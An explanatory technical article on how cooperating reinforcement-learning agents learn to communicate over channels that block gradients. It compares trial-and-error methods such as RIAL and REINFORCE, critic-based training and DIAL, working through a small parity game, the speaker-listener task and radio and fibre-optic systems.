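# How agents learn what to say when no gradient can pass through the message: counterfactual credit and critic-based training

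## What does it mean to learn a message, and when is a channel not differentiable?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs that observe, act and collect rewards) improve their behaviour by practising in a shared environment. In the cooperative kind, all the agents receive the same reward. Some systems also let the agents send each other messages, and designers often let training determine what the messages mean. Researchers call this learned, or emergent, communication. The problem of learning what to say also occurs in radio engineering, where a transmitter and a receiver can learn a code together, and in teams of language models that write to one another.

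The most direct way to train a sender is to calculate how the receiver's error would change if the message changed slightly, then adjust the sender accordingly. Often nobody can do this calculation, for example because the message is a symbol the sender drew at random, a paragraph of text, or a signal on a link with no known equation. The sender then has to learn from reward or from a model of reward, and a family of methods exists for doing this.

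### Private views and a shared reward

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version of the problem. At each time step, every agent gets a private observation of part of the world's state. It then picks an environment action, which changes the world, and a message, which other agents read and which has no direct effect on the world or the reward. The agents start with no agreed meanings for the messages. The *sender* is the agent that emits a message and the *receiver* is the agent that reads it, and one agent can be both.

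One test case for learning to communicate is an old riddle. Each day, a warden leads a randomly chosen prisoner into a room that contains only a light bulb with a switch. The prisoner in the room may declare that everybody has been there. If the declaration is true, they all go free, and if it is false, they all die. The bulb can carry a one-bit message, but "on" means nothing until the prisoners have agreed on a meaning for it. Searching through the possible agreements is infeasible because, with four prisoners and ten days, a single prisoner has 4<sup>88,572</sup> possible ways to behave.

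Agents need to learn what to say only because communication is limited. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if messages were free, instantaneous and noiseless, the best policy would be for every agent to share every observation at every step. An agent that can send only one bit or one short note has to choose what to convey.

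A *protocol* is the learned agreement between what senders emit and how receivers respond, and neither side is useful without the other. Foerster and colleagues observe that a sender that finds a useful message is rewarded only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender learns to avoid that message.

### The vocabulary, in a restaurant

In an imaginary restaurant, the waiter can see only the guests and the cook can see only the stove. They communicate only through a coloured card, and they pool their tips.

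A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action or message based on what the agent has observed. For example, the waiter's policy might be to show the red card eight times out of ten when a table looks hurried. In nearly all the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted. In the restaurant, it is the tips from now until closing time, with later tips counting for a little less. A *Q-value* is the expected return after a given action, or joint action of several agents, in a given situation. An example is the discounted tips the staff can expect for the rest of the night if the waiter shows red to this table now, while the cook has three pans going.

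A *critic* is a network that developers train over many episodes to estimate returns. They use it only to train policies, and it does not choose actions itself. A *centralised critic* takes in all agents' observations and actions.

The *policy gradient* is the update that makes a sampled action more likely in proportion to a score for how well it turned out. If the waiter shows red and the evening goes well, the waiter becomes slightly more likely to show red next time. This requires no derivative with respect to the action, and the waiter doesn't need to know how the card affected the cook's plans.

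In *centralised training, decentralised execution*, agents can learn from information beyond what each observes, but afterwards each acts only on its own observations and the messages it receives. Amato notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined the term. He uses it broadly, counting any information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack afterwards.

Agents that learn together from a shared reward face two problems. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much one agent's action or message contributed to that reward. *Non-stationarity* is the change in an agent's learning problem that the other agents cause by learning. In *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020) argue that messages make both worse, because agents must learn both how to act and a communication protocol from one reward,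 and the usefulness of a message shifts whenever the receiver's policy does. In their setting, each message is a few bits long and arrives one time step late.

### Where the chain rule stops

Write θ for the sender's parameters, *m* for the message and *L* for the receiver's error. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{dL}{dm}\cdot\frac{dm}{d\theta}.$$

The factor dL/dm measures how the receiver's error responds to a small change in the message, and dm/dθ measures how the message responds to a small change in the sender's parameters θ. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, multiplies such factors backwards from the error to the parameters. A *differentiable channel* allows this calculation, so the receiver's error can be used to work out how the sender should change. One missing factor stops the calculation. A factor can be missing because the derivative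 carries no information, or because it exists but the trainer cannot access it. People use "non-differentiable" for both cases, which causes some confusion.

Sampling or rounding a symbol stops the gradient from passing through the message. Suppose the sender's network gives the symbol 1 a probability of 0.700 and samples a 1. If a small change in the parameters raises that probability to 0.701, the same random number still produces a 1. With the random number fixed, the derivative of the message is therefore zero everywhere except at the point where the symbol jumps. But zero is the wrong gradient for the average reward, which does change because 1 now comes up slightly more often. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) describes the sampled value as blocking the path from the parameters to the cost. Rounding causes the same problem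 without randomness, since a small change in a number rarely changes what it rounds to.

Rounding is hard to avoid in practice. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), a tutorial review, lists hardware quantisation among the reasons why practical radio links have no usable gradient. Choosing whether to send a message is also a yes-or-no step, as *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) notes. One common fix is a *relaxation*, which replaces the discrete symbol with a differentiable continuous value during training. According to the survey, the usual relaxation, the Gumbel-softmax trick, gives biased gradients and adds a setting to tune.

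*Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between two ways of training agents to communicate. Treating messages as discrete actions suits a digital link, but learning is inefficient and often ends at a worse policy. Backpropagation is efficient but traditionally assumes real-valued messages, typically vectors of 32-bit numbers. The paper builds on a technique that avoids this trade-off by having the sender and receiver share the same random noise. The sender adds the noise before rounding, and the receiver subtracts it afterwards. The result is equivalent to adding independent noise to the original number, so its derivative with respect to that number is exactly 1. The technique requires synchronised random-number generators at both ends and a receiver whose gradient the trainer can access.

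One reason to use discrete symbols is that digital links carry discrete data. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) gives another, which is that the discrete bottleneck is what makes such simulations multi-agent. On this view, two networks that pass real numbers forwards and gradients backwards are close to being a single network. Discrete symbols also make the agents' code more like human language.

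A written message is a long run of sampled symbols, so the gradient's path breaks at every one. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes how one language model samples tokens (word fragments) and sends them to another, which encodes them into its own internal numbers. Some systems now avoid the break by passing the internal numbers directly, but those that keep to text have to train in some other way. In *NeuroMAS*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) arrange language models in layers like the units of a neural network, with text on the connections, and do not attempt to backpropagate through that text. Each model adjusts only its own parameters, using the log-probability of its own text and a single reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

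A channel may be smooth but still count as non-differentiable if the learning algorithm cannot obtain its derivatives. Engineers have tried for about a decade to train a radio transmitter and receiver as one network, with the air between them as the channel. According to *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (2026), this is difficult because backpropagation needs an accurate, differentiable model of the channel, and real channels are often unknown and change with time. *End-to-End Optical Semantic Communication over a Nonlinear WDM Fiber Link* (2026) uses a numerical simulation of a fibre link and treats it as non-differentiable because its derivatives are unavailable to the learning algorithm. The researchers first train both ends over a simple stand-in that adds random noise. They then switch to the simulated fibre and alternate between ordinary gradient steps for the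 receiver and policy-gradient steps for the transmitter.

That alternation goes back at least to *Model-free Training of End-to-end Communication Systems* (2018), which reports the first system of this type trained directly over actual wireless and coaxial-cable links. The receiver can always be trained with its true gradient because it sits after the channel, so only the transmitter needs an approximation.

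**A message carried by an ordinary action.** Agents can inform one another through their actions even when they have no message channel. In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards, and giving a hint uses up one of the team's tokens. A player's choice of hint can convey more than the hint's literal content if the others know the convention. Any gradient from receiver to sender would have to pass through the rules of the game. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) passes gradients through a simulated world, using smoothing to make everything in it differentiable, including collisions, but the discrete symbols still caused difficulty.

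In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) fix a shared map between messages and hint-like actions, so that any agent can decode the message from the action it observes. They then train the agents as though they had a dedicated channel. The agents averaged 24.91 points out of 25 at Hanabi, against 23.81 for the best earlier learning algorithm. The shared map contributes a lot to this result, because the agents did not have to discover that hints could carry a code.

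No gradient can pass through the message when the receiver is closed, such as a commercial language model that the trainer can query but not open. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, train a small open model to write advice for such a model, using only the reward that the final answer earns. On the easiest level of a tax-calculation benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with advice from the untrained advisor, and 76.8% with advice from the trained one. The test set had only 25 cases, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but their order is informative because it shows that the untrained advisor's messages did harm. *RLPE* (2026) also trains a model to write prompts for another model that it can only query.

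### Three routes to the sender

Whatever the channel, training the sender requires a signal that indicates how to change its parameters. Existing methods supply this signal in one of three ways, or combine them.

| Route | What the sender receives | What training must have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Through the receiver's network | The derivative of the receiver's error with respect to each component of the message | The receiver's parameters; a differentiable link or a faithful stand-in; a continuous message during training |
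| Through a critic's message input | The derivative of the critic's estimated return with respect to each component of the message | Records of observations, messages and rewards from which to fit the critic; a continuous or relaxed message at its input |
| As a score on the log-probability | One number, which multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the message sent | The sender's own probabilities, and some estimate of how things turned out |

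DIAL, a method from Foerster and colleagues, passes gradients back through the receiver. This is attractive because the feedback is detailed. The sender of a message with ten components gets back ten numbers, each a measure of how one component should have differed.

The critic route replaces the real channel and receiver with a neural network, the critic, that estimates their joint effect. Because a neural network can be differentiated with respect to its inputs, the real channel need not be differentiable or even known. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, designed their method MADDPG for this situation and state explicitly that they do not assume a differentiable channel. If the critic's slope is wrong, the sender's updates go in the wrong direction. The method also needs a continuous action, or a continuous approximation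 of a discrete one, because there is no slope between discrete symbols such as 3 and 4.

The score route needs the least, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Let π(m|o) be the probability that the sender emits *m* after observing *o*, and let Q(m) be the expected return after *m* with the receiver's policy held fixed. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_m \pi(m|o)\,Q(m) = \sum_m Q(m)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(m|o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(m|o)\,\big].$$

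The last step uses the fact that the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. The formula doesn't require the derivative of Q, only that of the sender's own probabilities, which are smooth even when the message is not. The gradient can therefore be estimated by sampling a message, observing the return, and multiplying it by the gradient of that message's log-probability.

Schulman and colleagues note that score-based gradient estimates tend to be noisier than those that differentiate through the sample, and that the noise often grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions. A sender that emits a ten-symbol message gets back one number for all ten symbols, and that number also reflects what the receiver and the rest of the team did. Much of the research on non-differentiable channels is a search for a better number. It can be the raw reward, as in RIAL's simpler relatives,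 or the output of a centralised critic. A critic can also train a sender by supplying a gradient with respect to the message instead of a score for it, and Lowe and colleagues give both versions.

The routes can be combined. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), senders receive gradients from both the receivers' policy networks and the critics.

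### The parity game

A game small enough to solve by hand makes it possible to compare the routes exactly. The one here comes, with the receiver's actions renumbered as 0 and 1, from an appendix in which Foerster and colleagues explain why trial and error struggles. The sender sees a random bit *s*<sub>1</sub> and the receiver sees a random bit *s*<sub>2</sub>. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The sender emits a one-bit message *m*. The receiver reads it and picks a bit *a*, and the game ends. The team's reward is

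$$r = (-1)^{s_1+s_2+a},$$

which is +1 if the three bits add up to an even number and −1 if they do not.

The receiver therefore wins by playing 0 when the two private bits agree and 1 when they differ. This rule is *a* = *s*<sub>1</sub> XOR *s*<sub>2</sub>, where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. Without a message, the receiver cannot know whether the bits agree, so it wins half the time whatever it plays, and its average reward is 0. With a truthful one-bit message, it can win every time.

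Two protocols are perfect. In one, the sender emits *m* = *s*<sub>1</sub> and the receiver plays *s*<sub>2</sub> XOR *m*. In the other, the sender emits the opposite of *s*<sub>1</sub> and the receiver plays the opposite of *s*<sub>2</sub> XOR *m*. The rules of the game favour neither, so the agents have to gradually settle on the same one.

Now suppose the receiver is only partly trained. It plays *a* = *s*<sub>2</sub> XOR *m* with probability 0.6 and the other bit with probability 0.4. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so the winning action is 1.

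- If the sender emits *m* = 1, which equals *s*<sub>1</sub>, the receiver plays 1 with probability 0.6 and wins. Otherwise it loses. The expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.
- If the sender emits *m* = 0, the receiver plays 0 with probability 0.6 and loses. The expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The other three combinations of bits also give a value of +0.2 for the message *m* = *s*<sub>1</sub> and −0.2 for its opposite. In general, if the receiver follows the rule with probability *p*, the two messages are worth 2*p* − 1 and 1 − 2*p*. At *p* = 1 they are worth +1 and −1. At *p* = 0.4 they are worth −0.2 and +0.2, so the opposite message is now the better one. This is a minimal example of non-stationarity, because the values of the messages changed although the sender and the game did not.

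If the receiver ignores the message and picks at random, both messages are worth 0. The receiver could also ignore the message and, for example, always copy its own bit. The sum is then *s*<sub>1</sub> plus an even number, so the team wins when *s*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and loses when *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1. Both messages still have equal value for each *s*<sub>1</sub>, and that value averages to 0 over *s*<sub>1</sub>. The sender therefore has no reason to prefer either message, and so no reason to start sending anything the receiver could learn to use.

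Even with the receiver at *p* = 0.6, the sender gets only a weak signal about which message is better. Each game pays +1 or −1, never the average of 0.2, so the sender would need to try each message about 48 times before the 0.4 gap between their average payoffs was two standard errors from zero. Meanwhile the receiver is learning, so *p* does not stay at 0.6.

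## What happens when messages are learned by trial and error?

The simplest way to train a sender is to treat its message as one more action and reward the sender with the team's return. This works over any channel because it doesn't need the channel's derivative. However, the return measures only how well the team did, so the sender gets no information about which other message would have done better.

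### Reinforced inter-agent learning

Foerster and colleagues call their version reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL. It builds on deep Q-learning, in which a network predicts the Q-value of every available action and the agent usually takes the one with the highest predicted value. At each time step, an agent goes through the following cycle.

1. Its network takes in the current observation, the messages that other agents sent on the previous step, and the agent's own last action and message. The network is recurrent, meaning that it also carries forward a summary of earlier steps.
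2. The network outputs two lists of Q-values, one for the environment actions and one for the messages.
3. The agent picks the highest-valued entry from each list, except that one time in twenty it picks at random in order to explore.
4. The environment changes, the team receives its reward, and the other agents read the message on the next step.
5. Training moves the Q-values of the chosen action and the chosen message towards the reward plus the value that the network predicts for the next step.

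With separate lists for actions and messages, a network that handles ten actions and sixteen messages needs 26 outputs instead of one for each of the 160 combinations. Researchers still build RIAL this way. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026), an agent with a two-bit message learns a separate Q-value for each of the four bit patterns.

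Foerster and colleagues used deep Q-learning but turned off experience replay, in which the algorithm stores past experience and trains on random samples of it. They did this because old records mislead an agent whose teammates are also learning. In the parity game, the message *m* = *s*<sub>1</sub> is worth −0.2 while the receiver follows the rule with probability 0.4, and +0.2 once that probability reaches 0.6. Training on records from the earlier period would keep steering the sender away from what has become the better message.

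They also tried parameter sharing, in which all agents use copies of one network. The agents can still behave differently because they observe different things and each receives its own index number as an input. Sharing leaves fewer parameters to learn, and every agent's experience trains the same network. Sharing mattered a great deal in the prisoners' riddle, where four agents using RIAL without it did no better than agents that could not communicate. Even with sharing, no gradient passes from one agent to another.

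### The policy-gradient version

A sender can also learn without Q-values, by the score-based update from the previous section. After one sampled message *m* and a return *R*, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(m|o),$$

where α is a step size and *b* is a baseline, such as the average of recent returns. With *b* = 0 this is REINFORCE, the oldest and plainest policy-gradient algorithm. As Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the baseline can be anything that does not vary with the action. It leaves the average update unchanged and can reduce its noise. The average is unchanged because the probabilities of all the messages sum to 1, so a score common to all of them pushes the policy nowhere on average.

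*NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) follows what it describes as standard practice in emergent communication. A sender names a colour with one word, a receiver guesses which colour it meant, and REINFORCE trains the sender. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the receiver assigned to the right colour. This is less noisy than rewarding a win or a loss, because it doesn't depend on which colour the receiver happens to pick. To compute it, the trainer must know the right colour and have access to the receiver's probabilities.

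### The parity game, one play at a time

Suppose that in the parity game *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and the receiver follows the rule *a* = *s*<sub>2</sub> XOR *m* with probability 0.6. The sender has a single parameter θ, and a logistic function of θ gives the probability of *m* = 1, which starts at 0.5. At this starting point, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for *m* = 1 and −0.5 for *m* = 0. REINFORCE multiplies this gradient by the reward, so one play has four possible results.

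| Message | Result | Chance | Change to θ, before the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the better one) | win | 0.30 | +0.5 |
| 1 | loss | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| 0 | win | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| 0 | loss | 0.30 | +0.5 |

The average change is +0.1, which is the true gradient. But 40% of the individual steps go the wrong way.

The same noise appears in the rewards. One play of the better message returns +1 or −1, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.98. It takes (2 × 0.98 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 plays for the mean to lie two standard errors from zero. If the receiver followed the rule with probability 0.9, two or three plays would be enough, but with probability 0.51 the sender would need about 10,000. The signal is therefore weakest at the start, when the receiver barely responds to messages.

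The same noise affects Q-learning. With a step size of 0.1, the sender's estimate for the better message fluctuates around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so it often falls below zero.

If the receiver ignores the message, both messages lead to the same average reward, so the sender cannot learn to prefer one, however many times it plays. Foerster and colleagues point out that in RIAL the sender's average prediction error is zero for every message until a protocol exists, so its Q-values do not change on average.

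### Three difficulties

One formula describes the whole game. Let *p* be the probability that the receiver follows the rule, and *q* the probability that the sender emits *m* = *s*<sub>1</sub>. The average reward is then

$$J = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

The formula gives 1 for both perfect protocols, *p* = *q* = 1 and *p* = *q* = 0. It helps explain why trial and error struggles, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues list the reasons among the standing problems of multi-agent learning.

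The sender's problem is non-stationary because the sign of 2*p* − 1, which determines the better message, can change as the receiver learns. Suppose the sender leans towards one protocol, with *q* = 0.6, and the receiver leans towards the other, with *p* = 0.4. The sender's updates then push *q* down while the receiver's push *p* up. If both move at the same pace, they meet at one half and have no protocol.

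At *p* = *q* = 0.5, neither agent can improve the reward by changing alone, because the other agent's factor is zero. Sender and receiver have to explore in the same direction at the same time. Even if both reach 0.6, the average reward is only 0.04, and telling that apart from zero would take about 2,500 games.

The credit assignment problem is mild in the parity game because there are only two agents and one message. In larger teams, each agent's score also depends on everyone else's luck and exploration. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured this in a game where each agent places one unit of demand on one of several resources and all agents share the cost of overloading them. The variance of a single agent's policy-gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. Their agents send no messages,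 but a sender's score would contain the same noise. A message also affects the reward only through what the receiver does with it. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) links the sparse, noisy reward to the large amount of experience that learned protocols tend to need.

### Proposition 1

Lowe and colleagues consider a team of *N* agents who each start out equally likely to choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if all of them choose alike and 0 otherwise. In Proposition 1, Lowe and colleagues state that as the team grows, a policy-gradient step computed from a single game becomes less likely to point in the right direction, meaning that it has a positive inner product with the true gradient. The probability shrinks in proportion to 0.5<sup>*N*</sup>.

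The proof, in the appendix, uses the fact that the update is proportional to the reward, so a game that earns nothing produces no update. It also switches to a slightly different reward, which the team earns only if every agent chooses 1. That happens with probability 0.5<sup>*N*</sup>, and the update then correctly makes every agent more likely to choose 1 again. With ten agents, only one game in 1,024 produces an update, on average.

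The change of reward matters because, under the proposition's own reward, "everyone chooses 0" and "everyone chooses 1" pull equally hard in opposite directions at even odds, so the true gradient is exactly zero and no direction is correct. The same balance occurs at *p* = *q* = 0.5 in the parity game.

The result also covers only one game, in which rewards are rare, although Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite it as a formal demonstration that correct gradient steps become exponentially rarer as agents are added. Unrewarded plays in that game cause no step, so the agents learn slowly but aren't pushed in the wrong direction. Lowe and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate falls as the number of agents, *N*, grows. The average update falls faster, which makes it harder to distinguish from the noise. Their setup implies that the average needs 4(2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1) games to be two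 standard errors above zero, or 12 games for two agents and 4,092 for ten.

### The speaker-listener task

The proposition implies little about a team of two, yet the standard methods failed on a two-agent task in 2017. In this speaker-listener task, which Lowe and colleagues call cooperative communication, the sender (the "speaker") sees the colour of a target landmark and cannot move, so it only has to learn to communicate that colour. The receiver (the "listener") can move and sees three landmarks of different colours, but does not know which one is the target. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes a version in which the sender chooses among three messages at each step, and the receiver can stand still or move in one of four directions. Both receive the negative squared distance between the receiver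 and the target as their reward.

Lowe and colleagues trained each agent separately for 25,000 episodes with five standard algorithms, and the agents did not reliably learn the task with any of them. The algorithms included deep Q-learning (DQN); actor-critic, a policy gradient method that uses a learned critic to score actions; TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy; and DDPG, which follows the slope of a critic with respect to the agent's own continuous action.

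| Algorithm, applied to each agent separately | Episodes in which the receiver reached the target | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 32.0% | 0.456 |
| DQN | 24.8% | 0.754 |
| TRPO | 20.6% | 1.573 |
| Actor-critic | 17.2% | 2.071 |
| REINFORCE | 13.6% | 3.333 |

With a centralised critic, the figure was 84.0%. Even the low percentages in the table include some lucky successes, because a receiver that heads for the middle of the landmarks occasionally ends up near the right one.

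The typical failure was that the receiver headed for the middle. It learned to ignore the message, and under DDPG the sender repeated the same symbol whatever the target. A receiver that knows nothing about the target does best in the middle, because the average of several points has the smallest mean squared distance to them. Once the receiver has settled there, the sender's choice of message has no effect, just as in the parity game with a receiver that ignores messages.

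Lowe and colleagues suggest that the main cause of failure was the lack of a consistent training signal, because a sender that emits the right symbol is still penalised if the receiver walks the wrong way. They found that policy gradients could succeed when the receiver only had to reproduce the sender's observation in a single step, or when the starting positions were fixed and evenly spaced. Longer episodes gave the receiver more chances to act wrongly on a good message.

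Some independent learners did better in later experiments. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tuned nine algorithms on this task and let the agents share parameters. They identify a poor solution with a return of about −17, presumably the walk to the middle. Two independent policy-gradient methods, IA2C and IPPO, did better than this, at −12.60 and −13.10, while independent Q-learning scored −18.36. The best method with a centralised critic reached −10.68. The confidence intervals for IA2C and IPPO extend more than 3 points either way, so some runs may still have become stuck at the poor solution.

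Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the weakness of independent Q-learning to its use of experience replay, which supports Foerster and colleagues' decision to switch replay off. However, the comparison is uneven because the policy-gradient methods trained on ten times as many steps. The 2017 result is therefore best read as a failure of those algorithms with those settings, not as proof that independent learners cannot solve the task.

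Researchers still use the task. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a pair of agents learn a convention from reward, then changes the landmarks from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow. The old convention may no longer fit, and the agents have to build a new one.

### When the channel is a black box

Engineers still choose trial and error when they can send signals through a link but cannot differentiate it. Hassanpour, Wübben and Dekorsy (2026), in *Learning to Compress Over Arbitrary Channels*, give an example with three senders. Each sender receives its own noisy copy of the same source symbol, which has sixteen possible values, and compresses it into one of 8 to 32 possible messages. Each message then crosses a link that switches at random between a good state, which erases 5% of messages, and a bad state, which erases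 50%. One receiver estimates the source symbol from the messages that arrive.

The researchers train the three senders with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The senders all get the same reward, the log-probability that the receiver assigns to the true symbol. A critic that sees all three observations during training supplies the baseline. The receiver learns by ordinary gradients. Each sender is also penalized for using too much capacity, and this penalty needs no trial and error because it can be differentiated directly.

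At the same total rate, the learned senders conveyed more information about the source than Lloyd–Max quantisation, a classical way to round signals, across the reported range of noise levels and link conditions. The comparison does not show how much performance is lost by using trial and error instead of gradients. The closest gradient-based method needs a known, differentiable model of the link, so Hassanpour and colleagues could not run it on theirs.

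*End-to-End Optical Semantic Communication over a Nonlinear WDM Fiber Link* describes an optical-fibre system that gets around the difficulties above. The first stage of training, over the differentiable stand-in, gives both ends a rough protocol. This avoids what the researchers call a cold-start problem, in which random weights would leave the receiver with unstructured symbols and its rewards would give the transmitter almost no information. Over the simulated fibre, the researchers freeze each end while the other takes 50 steps, for 100 rounds, so neither has to learn while its partner is changing. The transmitter's baseline is a running average of past rewards.

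Each image of a handwritten digit becomes 128 symbols, and the policy gradient scores all 128 with a single number. At one standard launch power, the system still classified between 98.92% and 99.31% of the digits correctly over fibre links of 150 to 800 km. A conventional system that sent JPEG images with error correction reached about 85% at best and needed more symbols. But the chosen JPEG compression setting caused that 85% limit, since accuracy was the same with no fibre involved. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the conventional system behaves at long distances than of its best possible accuracy.

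Other designs use the same estimator in different places. *Variable-Length Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communication* (2025) applies it to an unknown channel that the trainer can only sample, and to the step that cuts a message short, which also has no useful derivative. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) derives a version that samples slightly altered copies of the system's parameters, scores each copy, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well.

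These systems have an easier job than the agents in the speaker-listener task, because each message gets its reward at once, the trainer knows the right answer, and the receiver learns from its true gradient. That is close to the single-step case in which Lowe and colleagues saw policy gradients succeed. Even so, *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* lists slower convergence as a drawback of reinforcement learning, and in some cases no guarantee of converging, though it credits the method with better results than other deep-learning training schemes over non-differentiable channels.

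## What does a gradient sent back through the channel give the sender?

When the trainer has access to the receiver's network, the sender can learn from more than the team's reward. Backpropagating the receiver's error through the message gives the direction in which to change each of the message's components, often from a single play. This requires a channel that is differentiable during training, or close enough to one that is.

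### Differentiable inter-agent learning

Foerster and colleagues introduced differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, alongside RIAL. The two methods use the same network design but differ in how agents learn what to send. A RIAL network predicts a Q-value for each possible message, while a DIAL network outputs the message itself as real numbers.

1. The sender's network takes in its observation and the messages from the previous step. It outputs Q-values for the environment actions and one real number *m* for each bit of the message.
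2. The discretise/regularise unit, or DRU, adds Gaussian noise to *m* and squashes the result with a logistic function, which gives a value between 0 and 1.
3. On the next step, the receiver's network reads this value along with its own observation, predicts Q-values for its actions and acts on them.
4. The trainer compares the prediction for the chosen action with the reward plus the predicted value of the following step, as in ordinary deep Q-learning, and squares the gap.
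5. Backpropagation carries the derivative of this squared error through the receiver's network to the incoming message, then through the DRU into the sender's parameters. If the receiver's later messages depended on this one, their effect on later errors comes back by the same path.
6. After training, the DRU drops the noise and the logistic function. It sends 1 if *m* is positive and 0 otherwise.

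Only the bits cross the channel once training is over, so execution is decentralised even though gradients pass between agents during training.

A gradient sent back through the channel gives the sender more information than RIAL does, because RIAL's error concerns only the message that was sent. A DIAL network also needs only four message outputs to choose among sixteen messages, one for each bit, while a RIAL network needs sixteen.

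### The parity game with a slope

Let the sender in the parity game emit a number *z* between −1 and +1, where +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. Suppose the receiver's estimate of the reward is

$$Q = 0.2\,z\,(-1)^{s_2+a}.$$

This receiver responds only weakly to messages. The factor 0.2 would be correct if the sender had so far sent its true bit six times out of ten. The derivative of the squared error is

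$$\frac{d}{dz}(Q-r)^2 = 2\,(Q-r)\cdot 0.2\,(-1)^{s_2+a} = 0.08\,z - 0.4\,(-1)^{s_1}.$$

The receiver's bit and action cancel out, because they flip the sign of the reward and the sign of the estimate's slope together. At *z* = 0, the derivative is −0.4 when *s*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and +0.4 when *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1. These are the four possible plays when *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1:

| *s*<sub>2</sub> | *a* | Reward | Slope of the estimate with respect to *z* | Derivative of the squared error |
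|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Training moves *z* against the derivative, so in every row *z* falls towards −1, the code for the sender's bit. A lost play is as useful as a won one, because the sender learns to send a message that would have led the receiver to expect the loss, and a receiver that expects a loss picks the other action. With REINFORCE, by contrast, 40% of the steps moved in the wrong direction when the receiver followed the rule with probability 0.6.

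Foerster and colleagues explain DIAL's advantage in the same terms. Before a protocol exists, the errors that train a RIAL sender average to zero. In DIAL, the gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the wins and losses no longer cancel.

The gradient still depends on the receiver. If the receiver's estimate has a factor *k* in place of 0.2, the derivative at *z* = 0 has size 2*k*. At *k* = 0.02, one play still gives the right direction, but the gradient is ten times weaker. At *k* = 0, the receiver's estimate ignores *z*, so the derivative is zero and the sender learns nothing. Likewise, the receiver can learn to use *z* only if *z* already varies with *s*<sub>1</sub>. Random starting weights usually put both agents slightly away from the point where neither can learn.

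The agents must still settle on one protocol. If *k* is negative, the derivative points towards the opposite code, which is right for that receiver. If the sender and receiver start out favouring different protocols, each pulls the other towards its own. With equal step sizes, the agent with the stronger initial preference keeps its protocol.

### The 2016 experiments

Foerster and colleagues compared DIAL and RIAL, each with and without parameter sharing, against agents that could not communicate. They reported learning curves averaged over several runs, with rewards scaled by the highest average reward possible for agents that see the true state.

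In the prisoners' riddle, the team earned 1 for a true declaration, −1 for a false one, and nothing if no prisoner declared in time. With three prisoners and six days, all four versions found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, but DIAL with parameter sharing got there much faster than RIAL. With four prisoners and ten days, DIAL with sharing again did best, and DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL with it.

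The researchers also worked out what the three-prisoner agents had learned. After the second day, a prisoner who entered the room could conclude that one prisoner had been there before if the light was on, and two if it was off.

The other two tasks used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In the colour-digit game, each of two agents saw a red or green digit, sent one bit and then chose one of two actions. The reward depended on both agents' colours and on whether their digits were odd or even. One bit could convey either the digit's colour or its parity, and parity counted twice as much towards the reward. The parity game is a simplified version of this task.

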